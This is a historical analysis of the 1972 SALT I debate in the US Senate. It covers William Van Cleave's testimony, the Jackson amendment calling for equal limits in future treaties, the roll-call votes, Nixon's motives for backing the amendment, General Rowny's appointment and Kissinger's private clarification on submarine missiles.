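On 25 July 1972, William Van Cleave, a professor at the University of Southern California, told the Armed Services Committee that the agreements were unsatisfactory "in and of themselves." He had worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1969 to 1971 and had advised the SALT delegation. The transcript, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (Van Cleave, 1972), lists only two senators present. The chairman, John Stennis, soon left to manage a military spending bill on the Senate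 floor. Jackson took the chair and asked all the questions, many of them leading. The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted the testimony in 2022.

Van Cleave compared the agreement with the situation in 1969, when the talks began, and objected to comparing it with a future without an agreement. In 1969 the Soviet Union had about as many ICBM launchers as the United States and had only just started to deploy modern missile submarines. A freeze then would have preserved some American lead. In August 1970, according to press reports he cited, the United States proposed equal levels instead. By May 1971 the Soviets reportedly had about 1,450 ICBMs and 400 SLBMs in service or under construction, and a year later the agreement allowed them more than 1,600 ICBMs and at least 740 SLBMs. He concluded that the United States had traded away its missile defence "for a doubling of the threat".

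This is a fair description of how the American position declined, but a weak argument for voting no. Van Cleave himself acknowledged that the Soviets had shown no interest in equality at the 1970 levels, and the Senate could not restore those levels by rejecting an agreement in 1972.

His attack on the administration's forecasts was better. He said that officials were now predicting 1,000 more Soviet ICBMs in five years and more than 90 modern submarines. Yet the Pentagon's reports of the previous two years had described silo construction as coming to a stop. They also implied a fleet of about 66 to 69 submarines by 1977, not far above the 62 the agreement allowed.

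Van Cleave's projection of 66 to 69 submarines seems to be lower than the 80 to 85 in the notes by Kissinger's staff because he started from completed boats, while they also included boats under construction. The staff put that Soviet total at about the same as the American one, which was 41. Adding eight or nine a year for five years gives 81 to 86. Van Cleave's figure is the fairer comparison because the ceiling of 62 applied to submarines in operation. On his count, the freeze meant four to seven fewer Soviet submarines in 1977, while on Kissinger's it meant about 20 fewer. The Soviets would still have to retire 240 old launchers to reach the full 950 modern tubes, a real benefit that Van Cleave hardly mentioned.

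Jackson then turned to what the Soviets could put in the silos they kept. They could replace the 313 SS-9s with a new heavy missile. Replacing them all within five years would take about 60 missiles a year, somewhat faster than the SS-9 had been deployed. Fitting MIRVs and replacing the smaller SS-11 as well could use nearly all the capacity the Soviet missile industry had shown. Van Cleave agreed that the Soviets would probably have done all this without an agreement, so he could not accept that the agreement halted their momentum.

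The two men feared that Minuteman, the main American ICBM, would become vulnerable to these new missiles between 1975 and 1977. Jackson reminded Van Cleave that Smith had described some remedies in October 1970, when the American proposal would have let the United States build 250 large missiles in hardened silos or move missiles to sea. The signed agreements ruled out both, except that the United States could exchange its 54 old Titans for submarine tubes. The ABM Treaty also allowed only 100 interceptors at one ICBM field. Van Cleave worried that the United States would have to fire its missiles on warning of an attack, before they could be destroyed.

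He went on to describe how a nuclear war might start. The Soviet Union destroys most American ICBMs with a quarter or a fifth of its force and keeps the rest in reserve. The president still has missile submarines, but if he uses them against Soviet cities, the Soviets will destroy American cities. He may decide not to respond. Knowing this, the Soviets take more risks in a crisis. In this argument, throw-weight and accuracy matter even when both countries can destroy each other.

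The scenario requires a Soviet leader willing to risk his country on the president's restraint. It also leaves out how much of the American force would survive. By Van Cleave's own count, one Poseidon submarine could carry 160 warheads. He answered that a submarine might look like a single target to the other side, but an attacker would have to find it first, which is much easier in port than at sea. His doubts about whether a president would use these weapons are harder to dismiss, because counting warheads cannot resolve them.

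Van Cleave still did not expect the Senate to reject the agreements, though he said he could not recommend approval himself. He thought senators who voted yes should make it "Yes, but…", with support for safeguards and new weapons and a firm time limit on the Interim Agreement. This was close to the Joint Chiefs' position on their assurances, but the Joint Chiefs supported the agreements.

Van Cleave testified again that day, in a closed session of a subcommittee that Jackson chaired. The U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973) contains the transcript. He blamed the result on the way Washington negotiated. The agencies bargained with each other until they had a position they thought the Soviets would accept, then presented it to Moscow with almost no room to retreat. "We negotiated with ourselves," he said. In his account, the Soviets repeated their demands and waited, while the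 United States' eagerness for an agreement increased the concessions it had to make. He was probably partly right, although he had left the government before the final year of bargaining. The simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union was building launchers and the United States was not. Better tactics might have won a few submarines but would have had trouble winning 648 launchers.

### Did the numbers matter?

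Fulbright and other liberal supporters of the agreements thought that such comparisons lost most of their meaning once each side could destroy the other. Humphrey thought the United States had enough weapons whether the newspaper's figures or Moorer's were right. He warned that the Soviets would never accept an American attempt to regain superiority and would build more weapons in response. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine valued the ABM Treaty because it left both countries open to retaliation, so that neither could seriously consider starting a nuclear war. Representative Chet Holifield, a former chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told the House that a study for his 1959 hearings had found that even a fairly mild attack would kill 60 million Americans, and both arsenals had grown many times larger since then.

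Muskie also thought the treaty weakened the case for MIRVs, whose original purpose was to get through a large missile defence. He was bitterly disappointed that the Senate took up the agreements just after a military spending bill that kept the build-up going. Senator Gale McGee of Wyoming also supported the treaty, but he thought the United States had to preserve its strength because he expected the Soviets to lose interest in negotiating if they held "all the chips".

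Muskie and Holifield had a strong case about all-out war, but their argument does not address the fear that other governments would see a smaller American force as a sign of decline. Laird had raised this fear in February, when he testified that a substantial Soviet lead in missile submarines could have a "tremendous effect" on American foreign policy. Van Cleave quoted this testimony back to the committee and pointed out that the agreement now allowed such a lead, and that Congress would make it look official by voting for the agreement.

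Early accounts of opinion among America's allies differed. Van Cleave, who was teaching in Europe that summer, said many defence specialists there were quite concerned. Niels Haagerup, writing for the Geneva conference, found that European comment was almost all favourable and that apparently nobody objected when the NATO Council first discussed the agreements. He thought most Europeans considered the nuclear balance robust and cared more about the general improvement in relations with Moscow. The two men may have talked to different people, and allied governments had reasons to be polite. Still, there was little sign in the summer of 1972 of the loss of confidence that Van Cleave predicted.

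### The statement of 9 May

Both sides in the Senate debate could accept that the agreement was meant to be temporary. The American delegation had tried to ensure that it would be when Smith read the Soviets a formal statement on 9 May 1972. The State Department tied the statement to Article XI of the ABM Treaty, which committed both countries to continue negotiating on offensive arms.

Smith said that the next round should "constrain and reduce on a long-term basis" the threats to each side's retaliatory forces, which for the United States meant the threat to Minuteman. He also warned that American supreme interests could be jeopardized if no fuller agreement followed within five years. By borrowing the wording of the treaty's withdrawal clause, he identified in advance one of the extraordinary events that would justify leaving.

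The House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted to give more weight to this unilateral statement and to the American statements about heavy missiles and mobile ICBMs. It said in its report that it would consider actions inconsistent with them grave matters of national security.

The threat to withdraw from the ABM Treaty was supposed to make Moscow negotiate, since the Soviets had wanted limits on missile defence. But Congress would have to pay for the defences that a withdrawal allowed, and Kissinger's staff had written that they could not get the full Safeguard system through Congress "under any circumstances". They hoped that a better defence for silos would be ready by the end of the Interim Agreement, but in 1972 it was only a concept. The five-year agreement expired in October 1977 without a fuller one to replace it, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty.

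### What the Soviets had built by 1977

Jackson and Van Cleave were right about how the Soviet Union would use its silos. According to the Heritage Foundation, it began deploying the first of four new types of ICBM in 1974, three of which carried MIRVs. One of them, the SS-19, replaced the SS-11 and was more than 60 percent larger in volume.

The Interim Agreement was meant to stop the Soviets from replacing light missiles with much larger ones. Kissinger told Congress on 15 June 1972 that its ban on converting light missiles into heavy ones rested on provisions the United States could verify, in particular the limit on enlarging silos. But the Soviets fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, without breaking that limit. They had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile, so Washington could complain only that they had ignored a unilateral statement. By 1979 the American government's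 glossary for SALT II listed the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light ICBMs.

Laird's remark about brakes was therefore accurate enough about launchers, but it seems a poor description of Soviet missiles. The Heritage Foundation goes too far when it treats the other predictions as equally mistaken. General Allison, the Joint Chiefs' representative on the delegation, had speculated that the Soviets would not put accurate MIRVs on all their SS-9s within the period Jackson was asking about. Smith had said they would not be able to destroy anywhere near 95 percent of American ICBMs during the five years. The start of deployment in 1974 does not disprove either claim. As late as December 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was still calling the growing vulnerability of land-based missiles a trend.

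The warhead count also supports the administration's case for the life of the agreement. Barnaby had predicted that the American lead would grow by 1977, and that the Soviets would need longer than that to turn their extra launchers into overall superiority. By common estimates, the United States still had about twice as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union when the agreement expired, so Jackson's warning about 1975 to 1977 was too early. But by then the Soviets had MIRVs on larger missiles, and the American lead no longer rested on a technology that only the United States had.

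## How did the Jackson amendment pass, and what did it require?

Jackson could no longer change the numbers in the Interim Agreement, so he tried to keep similar numbers out of the next one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved both agreements unanimously on 21 July, according to SRMSC, a website about the Safeguard missile defence complex in North Dakota. On 3 August the full Senate consented to the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, with James Buckley of New York voting against. That day Jackson offered his own version of the joint resolution on the Interim Agreement, and the Senate took six more weeks to finish work on the resolution.

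### The first draft

Jackson first proposed that Congress declare itself in favour of equal numbers of offensive weapons in the next treaty, according to a *New York Times* report of 4 August quoted in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also wanted to warn Moscow that Soviet steps that endangered American strategic forces would give the United States grounds for abrogating the Interim Agreement, even if the agreement permitted those steps.

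The warning was the more serious part because it could have given the United States a reason to cancel the agreement if the Soviets fitted MIRVs, even though the agreement allowed this and Jackson expected it.

Over lunch at the Soviet embassy in early August, Dobrynin complained to Kissinger about the resolution, asking how the Americans would feel if the Soviets attached their own reservations to something Nixon and Brezhnev had signed. He did not believe that Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader, would put his name to a resolution the White House did not support. He thought the harm to Washington would far outweigh any gain. Kissinger replied that the White House was not pushing the resolution and had declared its neutrality, and that he would see what he could still do.

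Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who advised Kissinger on Soviet affairs, had suggested a slightly different answer on 4 August. He proposed that Kissinger say the White House had not put Jackson up to the resolution and had been trying to change its language so that it would "create no problems for the USSR". Both answers were meant for a foreign ambassador, so neither is strong evidence of what Nixon wanted. But the White House was bargaining over the wording, so it was not neutral, and the *Times* had already reported that it apparently supported Jackson.

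Jackson changed the wording. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, put a *Baltimore Sun* editorial into the *Congressional Record* on 11 August. According to the *Sun*, the administration accepted numerical equality as a goal after Jackson dropped his threat of abrogation. The most likely explanation is that he dropped it in exchange for White House support, though the editorial does not say so. The administration already opposed reservations, and the threat would have qualified an agreement Nixon had signed, whereas the call for equality concerned a future treaty.

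### An endorsement with a disclaimer

Under the remaining text, Congress would mainly ask the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. Jackson said that the word "intercontinental" excluded the American aircraft in Europe and on carriers that the Soviets wanted to count.

The White House supported the amendment's wording but not Jackson's reading of it. On 9 August Ronald Ziegler, Nixon's press secretary, said that the United States "does not endorse that elaboration" and that the negotiators should settle such matters in the next round of talks. The same day, according to the *Sun*, a Pentagon spokesman said that SALT ruled out American superiority in numbers of missiles, so "we are recommending technological superiority". In about a week the administration had gone from claiming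 to be neutral to endorsing a call for numerical equality while recommending technological superiority. Mansfield told the Senate on 11 August that there was "a great deal of confusion about it."

A dispute about submarines made the debate more bitter. Newspapers reported that the Soviets had lied during the negotiations by claiming 48 modern missile submarines when American intelligence could find only 42. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri later attributed the charge to Jackson. Fulbright answered it in the *Congressional Record* of 17 August by quoting Kissinger, who had acknowledged to reporters in Moscow on 26 and 27 May that the two sides' counts differed. The Soviet figure could therefore hardly have deceived the American negotiators.

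### What Jackson meant by equality

*The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by arms control analyst Michael Krepon, collects several of Jackson's statements from the debate. The last row of the table comes from the Senate debate of 14 September.

| Date in 1972 | What Jackson wanted to be equal |
|---|---|
| 3 August | Land-based ICBMs and sea-based missiles |
| 11 August | Numbers of launchers, taking account of throw-weight |
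| 14 August | "Intercontinental strategic weapons", and also launchers, taking account of throw-weight |
| 7 September | ICBMs, SLBMs and intercontinental bombers |
| 14 September | Numbers of intercontinental strategic forces, taking account of size or throw-weight |

The definition of 7 September added heavy bombers, which removed 40 to 49 percent of the American shortfall of 648 launchers. The remark of 3 August could mean that the two sides should have equal numbers of each type of missile. That would have been stricter than the Joint Chiefs' equal aggregates, which let each side choose its own mix of weapons.

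Throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift, made Jackson's demand harder to meet. Even with equal numbers of launchers and bombers, the Soviets' heavy ICBMs could have given them a large advantage in missile throw-weight. Muskie understood Jackson to mean the throw-weight of missiles only, so American bombers would count as units but their large payloads would not add to the American throw-weight total.

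On 7 September Jackson claimed that he had "said repeatedly" that the three kinds of weapon should be balanced. This was somewhat overstated, since his formula of 3 August left out bombers. But he may have been clarifying his position as other senators questioned him, and including bombers helped the Soviets' case more than his own. He consistently refused to let the American lead in warheads make up for fewer launchers, or to count American aircraft in Europe.

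The text of the amendment contained none of these definitions, which helped Jackson find supporters. Stennis, the Armed Services chairman, was a co-sponsor. On 15 August he told the Senate that a permanent treaty had to balance launchers, warheads, destructive power and potential growth, and that he understood this to be the main aim of the equality clause. Because the United States led in warheads, it could have accepted fewer launchers on Stennis's reading, but not on Jackson's.

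Krepon thinks Jackson deliberately left his definition of equality out of the amendment. He compares the amendment to "motherhood and apple pie" and argues that Jackson was laying the foundation for criticising whatever agreement came next. As the amendment's sponsor, Jackson could judge how well the executive branch had followed it, and he later found that President Carter's SALT II treaty had failed to meet its terms. Krepon infers this plan partly from later events. Jackson openly explained his definition on the floor for weeks, but because it was not in the law, he could keep explaining it after the vote.

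### The debate of 14 September

By mid-September the Senate still could not agree on a time limit for debate. Scott told reporters that the Jackson amendment was the obstacle, according to a record of the briefing held by the Ford Library. Twenty-one senators, including Jackson and Scott, signed a motion to end the debate, which needed two-thirds of those voting. The motion passed 76 to 15 on 14 September, according to that day's *Congressional Record*.

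Fulbright supported the agreement but voted against ending the debate that was delaying it. James Allen, an Alabama Democrat, voted the same way because he opposed limiting debate on principle. Allen co-sponsored the Jackson amendment but still intended to vote against the agreement, which he said froze the United States into nuclear inferiority.

Fulbright then proposed replacing Jackson's text with his own, which said Congress would support further negotiations "on the basis of overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking into account all relevant factors of quality and quantity. He took the word "sufficiency" from Nixon, who had defined it as having enough force to deter an attack. Fulbright thought the United States already had this, along with more deliverable destructive power than the Soviet Union. He complained that Jackson wanted the country to catch up wherever it was behind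 in numbers. He also feared that the amendment would make the Soviets doubt American good faith, just as newspapers were carrying hopeful reports from Kissinger's latest trip to Moscow.

Jackson, who now had 44 sponsors, said Fulbright's language would cancel his own. He made three serious points against it:

- The ABM Treaty already gave each side the same number of sites, interceptors and large radars, and the Soviets had insisted on this. They could hardly object to the same principle for offensive weapons.
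- The American lead in MIRVs was temporary, so the United States should not accept permanently lower numbers in return for it.
- Washington could not verify limits on quality, because it had no way of knowing how many warheads a Soviet missile carried or how accurate it was.

The point about MIRVs was good, and the Soviets began deploying their own in 1974. The point about verification was also strong, although it partly applied to Jackson's own interest in throw-weight. The ABM Treaty was a weaker precedent because it is easy to define equal numbers for one kind of weapon but much harder for missiles and bombers of different sizes, when each country leads in something.

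The amendment concerned the limits in a treaty, and a country can accept a limit without building up to it, so Fulbright was wrong to suggest that the amendment would require the United States to catch up. Jackson hoped the Soviets would reduce their forces instead. He called the amendment a "golden opportunity" for them to stop building submarines at once and dismantle some ICBMs, many of which he considered obsolete.

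Muskie, who chaired the arms control subcommittee, thought it was unrealistic to insist on exact equality in a few kinds of weapon. If the Senate did so, he said, either the talks would fail or both sides would build until they were equal in everything. He called the Jackson formula a "prescription for an accelerated arms race." He did not object to equal numbers of missiles and bombers as a possible result, but he opposed making them a minimum condition before the talks began, because accuracy, geography, the survival of weapons under attack and many other things also affected the balance. This was the best argument against the amendment, because it did not depend on trusting the Soviets or dismissing the importance of numbers.

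Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, said that senators who voted for the amendment were committing themselves as well as advising the president. Javits said he might decide the following year that he wanted superiority, and he did not want to "lock" himself into parity. He was wrong that Jackson's demand concerned only ICBMs, but he understood that a senator who had voted for equal limits in 1972 would have to explain himself if he voted for unequal ones later.

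Alan Cranston of California, who had just spent a week in the Soviet Union, reported that everyone there who expressed an opinion was dismayed by the amendment. He admitted that most of them were American journalists and diplomats. Dobrynin's complaint to Kissinger is better evidence of what the Soviet government thought.

The Senate rejected Fulbright's substitute by 48 votes to 38. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, and more than twenty Democrats, many of them southerners, voted against it. George McGovern, the Democratic candidate for president, was absent.

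Symington, who had served on the Armed Services and Foreign Relations Committees, then tried to delete the word "intercontinental" from the amendment. He said that American fighters based abroad could reach Moscow with one refuelling at most. The United States also had 14 first-line aircraft carriers that could attack from several directions. He asked whether Jackson would leave Soviet carriers out of the balance if they could destroy American cities. Kissinger had defended the Interim Agreement in May by pointing to these same forces and to the heavy bombers.

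Jackson had argued earlier that day that these aircraft defended America's allies, who would not take part in the talks. Symington replied that the United States controlled the weapons and could consult its allies while it negotiated. He was right that if aircraft in Europe made the unequal numbers of 1972 acceptable, it was inconsistent to ignore them in the next agreement. But he went too far in saying that a meaningful agreement would be impossible unless the Senate removed the word. The word stayed, and the two governments later agreed on limits that left these aircraft out.

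### The votes

The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September, according to the roll call in *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* on Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Krepon dates the vote to 11 September, but the Senate debate shows that Jackson called up his amendment only on the morning of the 14th, after the vote to end debate. Some accounts give the first House vote as 329 to 7, but Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* gives 330 to 7.

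| Date in 1972 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Senate consents to the ABM Treaty | 88 | 2 |
| 18 August | House passes the joint resolution without Jackson's amendment | 330 | 7 |
| 14 September | Senate ends debate | 76 | 15 |
| 14 September | Senate rejects Fulbright's substitute | 38 | 48 |
| 14 September | Senate adopts Jackson's amendment | 56 | 35 |
| 14 September | Senate passes the joint resolution | 88 | 2 |
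| 25 September | House accepts the Senate's text | 308 | 4 |

The final Senate vote is easy to confuse with the vote on the ABM Treaty because the totals were the same. Voteview records that the Senate replaced everything after the opening words of the House resolution with its own text, including the amendment. Only two senators then voted no, so almost everyone who had opposed the amendment accepted it to save the agreement. The House never voted on the amendment separately. On 25 September it accepted all the text the Senate had inserted, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*.

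### What the law asked for

At the start of Public Law 92-448, Congress endorsed the parts of the declaration of Basic Principles that dealt with the danger of military confrontation. Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the declaration in Moscow on 29 May. In it, the two governments promised to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and to exercise restraint. They agreed that attempts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with these aims, and that peaceful relations required each to recognise the other's security interests "based on the principle of equality".

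As a result, the law uses the word "equality" in two ways. In the Basic Principles it describes how the two governments should treat each other. Cranston told the Senate that the Soviets were proud to have their equal status recognised. In Jackson's section it concerns the size of each side's forces. A Soviet negotiator could reasonably have cited the first meaning to argue against the second, because American bombers near the Soviet border affected Soviet security whether or not Jackson called them intercontinental.

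Jackson's section came at the end of the resolution. The Senate changed parts of it before the final vote but kept the equality clause as the clerk had read it out on 14 September. The main clauses are listed below in order.

Congress supported the "stated policy" that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests. This was Smith's statement of 9 May with an added condition that the failure also had to threaten the survival of American deterrent forces. The clause also left out Smith's point that the United States could then withdraw from the ABM Treaty. It was therefore milder than what Smith had already told the Soviets, and much milder than Jackson's first draft.

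Congress recognised how hard it was to keep the strategic balance stable while technology was changing quickly. This recognition supported Jackson's argument that the American lead in MIRVs would not last, but required no action.

**Equality.** Congress recognised the principle of equality in the ABM Treaty and "urges and requests the President to seek a future treaty" without lower limits for the United States. Almost every word leaves the president some freedom:

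- "Urges and requests" is advice, and "seek" concerns what the president tries to get rather than what he achieves.
- "Treaty" does not clearly cover another interim agreement.
- "Limits" means what each side may have, so the United States could choose to have less.
- "Inferior" works in one direction only. A treaty that gave the United States higher limits than the Soviet Union would have satisfied the request.
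- "Inter alia", Latin for "among other things", meant that equal limits were not the only thing a treaty should achieve.

In one clause, Congress said that the success of the agreements depended on "a vigorous research and development and modernization program". The Joint Chiefs had asked Laird for almost the same thing on 2 June. Jackson was writing into law part of what they wanted in return for supporting SALT, although the clause did not provide any money. Javits objected to the wording that the program would lead to a "prudent strategic posture", because it implied that the country did not already have one. He said he would try to change it.

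Jackson's section did not change the Interim Agreement's terms or make the president's authority to accept it depend on what he did next. Nixon could legally have accepted the agreement and then ignored the request that future agreements give both countries equal numbers. Some popular accounts wrongly say that the Senate made equal numbers in future agreements a condition of ratification.

But the request had political force. Fulbright argued against instructing the negotiators in advance because the Senate would vote on the next agreement anyway. That coming vote also meant the negotiators had to take the request seriously, since 56 senators had just voted for equal limits and 34 could block a treaty without them.

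### Why Nixon supported it

At one o'clock on 18 September, four days after the Senate vote, Nixon spoke with Jackson for nine minutes. The Nixon Foundation has a log that lists the subjects they discussed but not what they said. The subjects were the next phase of SALT, the administration's position and possible actions, and the House of Representatives, including Thomas Morgan, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. The House had passed its resolution without Jackson's amendment, so a conference committee of members from both houses might have weakened or removed it.

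Nixon then called William Timmons, who handled his relations with Congress. Another Nixon Foundation log shows that they discussed the amendment, the conference and the House leaders. The University of Virginia's Miller Center has a log of a third conversation, evidently from the same period, in which Nixon and Kissinger discussed Morgan, the conference and Jackson's language. A week after Nixon spoke to Jackson, the House accepted the Senate's text without a conference. The logs strongly suggest that Nixon was trying to protect the amendment, despite what Kissinger had told Dobrynin in August, but they do not prove that he caused the House to accept the Senate's text.

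Nixon had little to lose by backing the amendment once Jackson had removed the threat of abrogation. It didn't change the agreement he had signed, and it left the next one to the negotiators. Moscow complained, but the two governments still exchanged the final documents on 3 October. Ziegler's disclaimer also let Nixon support the amendment without accepting Jackson's definition of equality.

Nixon needed Jackson's help to get money for Trident and the B-1, though not his vote to pass the agreements, which had overwhelming support. It also helped Nixon that Jackson, the best-known Democratic hawk, put his worries on record and voted for SALT instead of joining the right-wing revolt Nixon had feared in May.

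They spoke less than two months before the election. The log of their conversation lists the election next to Boeing and the supersonic transport, an airliner Boeing had hoped to build in Jackson's home state. The amendment also divided the Democrats, with Jackson and many southerners on one side and Fulbright, Muskie and Humphrey on the other. McGovern was already open to attack on defence. On 17 August Scott had reminded the Senate that it had rejected McGovern's proposal for a $4 billion cut by about four to one. Muskie said the administration's motives for supporting Jackson "remain unclear", but the campaign was surely one of them.

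The amendment could also strengthen the American position in the next round of talks, which Krepon lists among Jackson's aims. American negotiators could tell the Soviets that Congress would not accept another agreement with unequal limits, and the 56 votes made this credible. Congress revived the demand for equal levels that the United States had reportedly made in 1970. There is less direct evidence that Nixon was thinking about this than about the election, though he and Jackson discussed the next phase of SALT.

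The White House risked having the same argument used against it. If American negotiators later wanted to accept fewer launchers in return for limits on Soviet MIRVs or heavy missiles, they would have to persuade the Soviets and also justify the trade to Jackson, who could cite the law against it.

Nixon signed the joint resolution on 30 September and called the agreement "the beginning of a process". He also spoke to Jackson that day. According to the Nixon Foundation, the topics included the amendment, Fulbright, the officials who had worked on SALT and a possible firing.

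## What else did Jackson obtain from the White House?

On 30 September 1972, the day Nixon signed the joint resolution, he and Kissinger talked to Jackson about who should work on arms control in future. Five months later Jackson got the officer he wanted as the Joint Chiefs' representative at the next round of talks. None of this appears in a statute. The evidence comes from Admiral Moorer's diary, a list of the subjects discussed on a White House tape, and the memories of the people involved.

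### The conversation of 30 September

The Nixon Library catalogues the recording as conversation 789-4. It covers at most seventeen minutes, up to 10:34 a.m., when Kissinger and Jackson left the Oval Office. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* (2003) lists the subjects in order but does not show who raised them or what anyone said.

Several of the subjects concern the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961 to advise the president on arms control. Gerard Smith directed the agency and headed the SALT delegation. Raymond Garthoff, whose name comes up repeatedly, was a State Department specialist on the Soviet Union who had worked with the delegation. The archivists listed a cable from Helsinki, a possible firing and its timing, the 1972 election, leaks, a *New York Times* reporter, discussions with the Soviets and an American fallback position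 near his name. "Uganda" comes right after "Foreign Service", perhaps as a suggested posting. Loyalty and ideology appear later.

The three men were probably discussing whether Garthoff had told outsiders too much and whether to wait until after the election to remove him. But a list of subjects is not enough to establish that anyone accused him of leaking, let alone that he did. Garthoff stayed in government, and President Carter later made him ambassador to Bulgaria.

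They also considered a role in the administration for Secor Browne, the chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board and an aeronautical engineer who spoke Russian. In the log, this appears next to Smith's name with a mention of the role of the agency's administrator, so Browne may have been a candidate for Smith's job, though he did not get it.

Then they discussed Lieutenant General Edward Rowny of the Army, including his education, his work on air mobility and a possible promotion. The archivists guessed, in brackets, that a "replacement" mentioned here was for General Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, but an Army officer could not have taken that post. The replacement was more likely for General Royal Allison, the Joint Chiefs' representative at SALT and another Air Force officer, though his name does not appear in the log.

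### Allison and Rowny

The Joint Chiefs had picked Allison themselves. In an interview for WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, he recalled that when Nixon needed a military officer for the delegation, the Chiefs "sent my name forward."

Jackson wanted Allison out of the talks. *JCS and National Policy*, the 1973–1976 volume of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, quotes his complaint to Moorer in February 1973 that Allison had been unable to answer questions at the 1972 hearings. Moorer gave Admiral Zumwalt a different explanation, that Allison had "set about to refute" Jackson's argument that the Soviets could destroy practically all the Minuteman silos if there were no missile defences. When Allison himself asked why, Jackson told him he had joined the "crowd of disarmers" on the delegation and failed to give strong military advice.

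The charge looks unfair. In late 1972 Allison was urging the Chiefs to oppose any limit on throw-weight, because the Soviets might demand limits on American modernisation in return. He also wanted to reject a Soviet proposal to ban new "destabilizing" weapons. Allison sent Jackson a detailed rebuttal, but Moorer, who read a draft, would not endorse it. Moorer thought the letter made Allison look strong by shifting the blame to Moorer and the Chiefs.

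Between 5 and 7 February the service chiefs nominated possible successors. The Air Force proposed Lieutenant General Louis Wilson, the Navy proposed Vice Admiral Frederick Michaelis and the Army proposed Rowny. Elliot Richardson, who had succeeded Laird as secretary of defense, told Nixon that Rowny and Michaelis were equally suitable. On 23 February Kissinger told Moorer that the president was perfectly willing to accept Michaelis.

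Moorer went directly to Jackson, who would not change his mind. Jackson argued that choosing an Army officer would avoid another fight between the Navy and the Air Force over whether missiles belonged at sea or on land. According to Moorer's diary, Jackson also said he needed "his man" on the delegation. The next day Moorer advised Richardson not to spend any political capital on the matter. On 1 March Moorer "read the riot act" to Rowny, telling him that he was working for the chairman and "not working for Jackson". The White House announced Rowny's appointment a week later.

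Rowny told the story differently in an oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Representative, Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*. He said that when he came to Washington to brief Moorer, he learned that Jackson and Kissinger had struck a deal. Kissinger wanted Jackson's support for the ABM Treaty, and "as part of the payment" Jackson would name the Joint Chiefs' representative. Rowny said he did not want the job because he had spent a year and a half on the European troop reduction talks and hoped for a fourth star. Moorer, who had an admiral in mind, promised to stop the appointment but acknowledged the next day that he had failed.

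This fits the diary well. Michaelis was an admiral, and Moorer gave up within a day of seeing Jackson. The accounts differ on what Nixon wanted in return. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history, says that Nixon gave Jackson the "unusual privilege" of choosing Rowny because the next agreement would be a treaty and need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The chapter cites the Joint Chiefs' history for this, so the two official histories amount to one source on the point.

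| | Rowny's account | The official histories |
|---|---|---|
| What Nixon wanted | Jackson's support for the ABM Treaty | Jackson's support for SALT II |
| Who made the arrangement | Jackson and Kissinger, with Nixon's approval | Jackson insisted and Nixon was inclined to agree |
| Moorer's part | He objected and lost | He objected and lost |
| Basis | Memory of what Rowny heard at the time | For Moorer's part, his diary |

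Nixon did not need Jackson's vote for the ABM Treaty, though he may have wanted to reward him for not leading a revolt. The 30 September conversation supports Rowny's account of the timing, because it put Rowny's name before the president four months before the Chiefs made their nominations. But Kissinger's message about Michaelis suggests that Nixon had made no firm promise, unless Kissinger preferred to let Jackson reject Michaelis himself.

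The most likely explanation is an understanding in the autumn of 1972 that served both purposes. It is documented that Jackson demanded Allison's removal and got the successor he wanted. Rowny alleges that this was in exchange for the ABM Treaty, but he does not claim to have been present when the deal was made.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1973

Smith left the government in January 1973, and Nixon divided his two jobs of directing the agency and leading the SALT negotiations. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, took over the delegation. Fred Iklé, a strategist from the RAND Corporation, became director of the agency on 10 July 1973 and stayed until January 1977, according to the Office of the Historian. The agency therefore had no permanent head for about six months while the second round of SALT was under way.

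| Post | During SALT I | Successor | Evidence of Jackson's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs' representative | Allison | Rowny, March 1973 | Strong: Moorer's diary records his demands |
| Head of the SALT delegation | Smith | Johnson, early 1973 | Weak: Smith came up on 30 September |
| Director of the agency | Smith | Iklé, July 1973 | Weak: the log points to Browne, not Iklé |

The agency also shrank. Later accounts commonly say that its budget was cut by about a third and that most of its senior officials had left by 1974. These figures are less certain than the dates of the appointments, and neither shows who asked for the cuts. Veterans of SALT I, including Garthoff, described a purge and linked it to Jackson. They were well placed to know who had left, but their own side had lost.

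There are other explanations for the departures. After his re-election, Nixon asked his senior appointees throughout the government for their resignations, and the Pentagon also got a new secretary. Nixon and Kissinger had also hidden their private 1971 talks with Dobrynin from Smith, long before Jackson complained about the delegation. They probably needed little persuading to weaken the agency, and Jackson's complaints gave them a political reason to do it.

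### The Clarification of 24 July 1972

While Jackson pressed the Senate for equal limits, he did not know that Kissinger had privately changed what one of the existing limits meant.

Kissinger signed a private Clarification with Dobrynin on 24 July. The *Protocol to the Interim Agreement* (1972), in the "The World and Japan" Database, counts modern missiles on any type of submarine. Kissinger had insisted on this before the summit, telling Smith on 21 May that it was "imperative" to include modern missiles "no matter on what submarine they are deployed."

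Because the Clarification tied "modern" to the missiles on recent nuclear-powered boats, the Soviets could in principle have avoided the ceiling in four steps:

1. The Soviet Union develops a new submarine missile.
2. It puts the missile on diesel submarines and never on a recent nuclear one.
3. The missile is new, but it does not meet the definition of "modern".
4. Its launchers do not count towards the 950.

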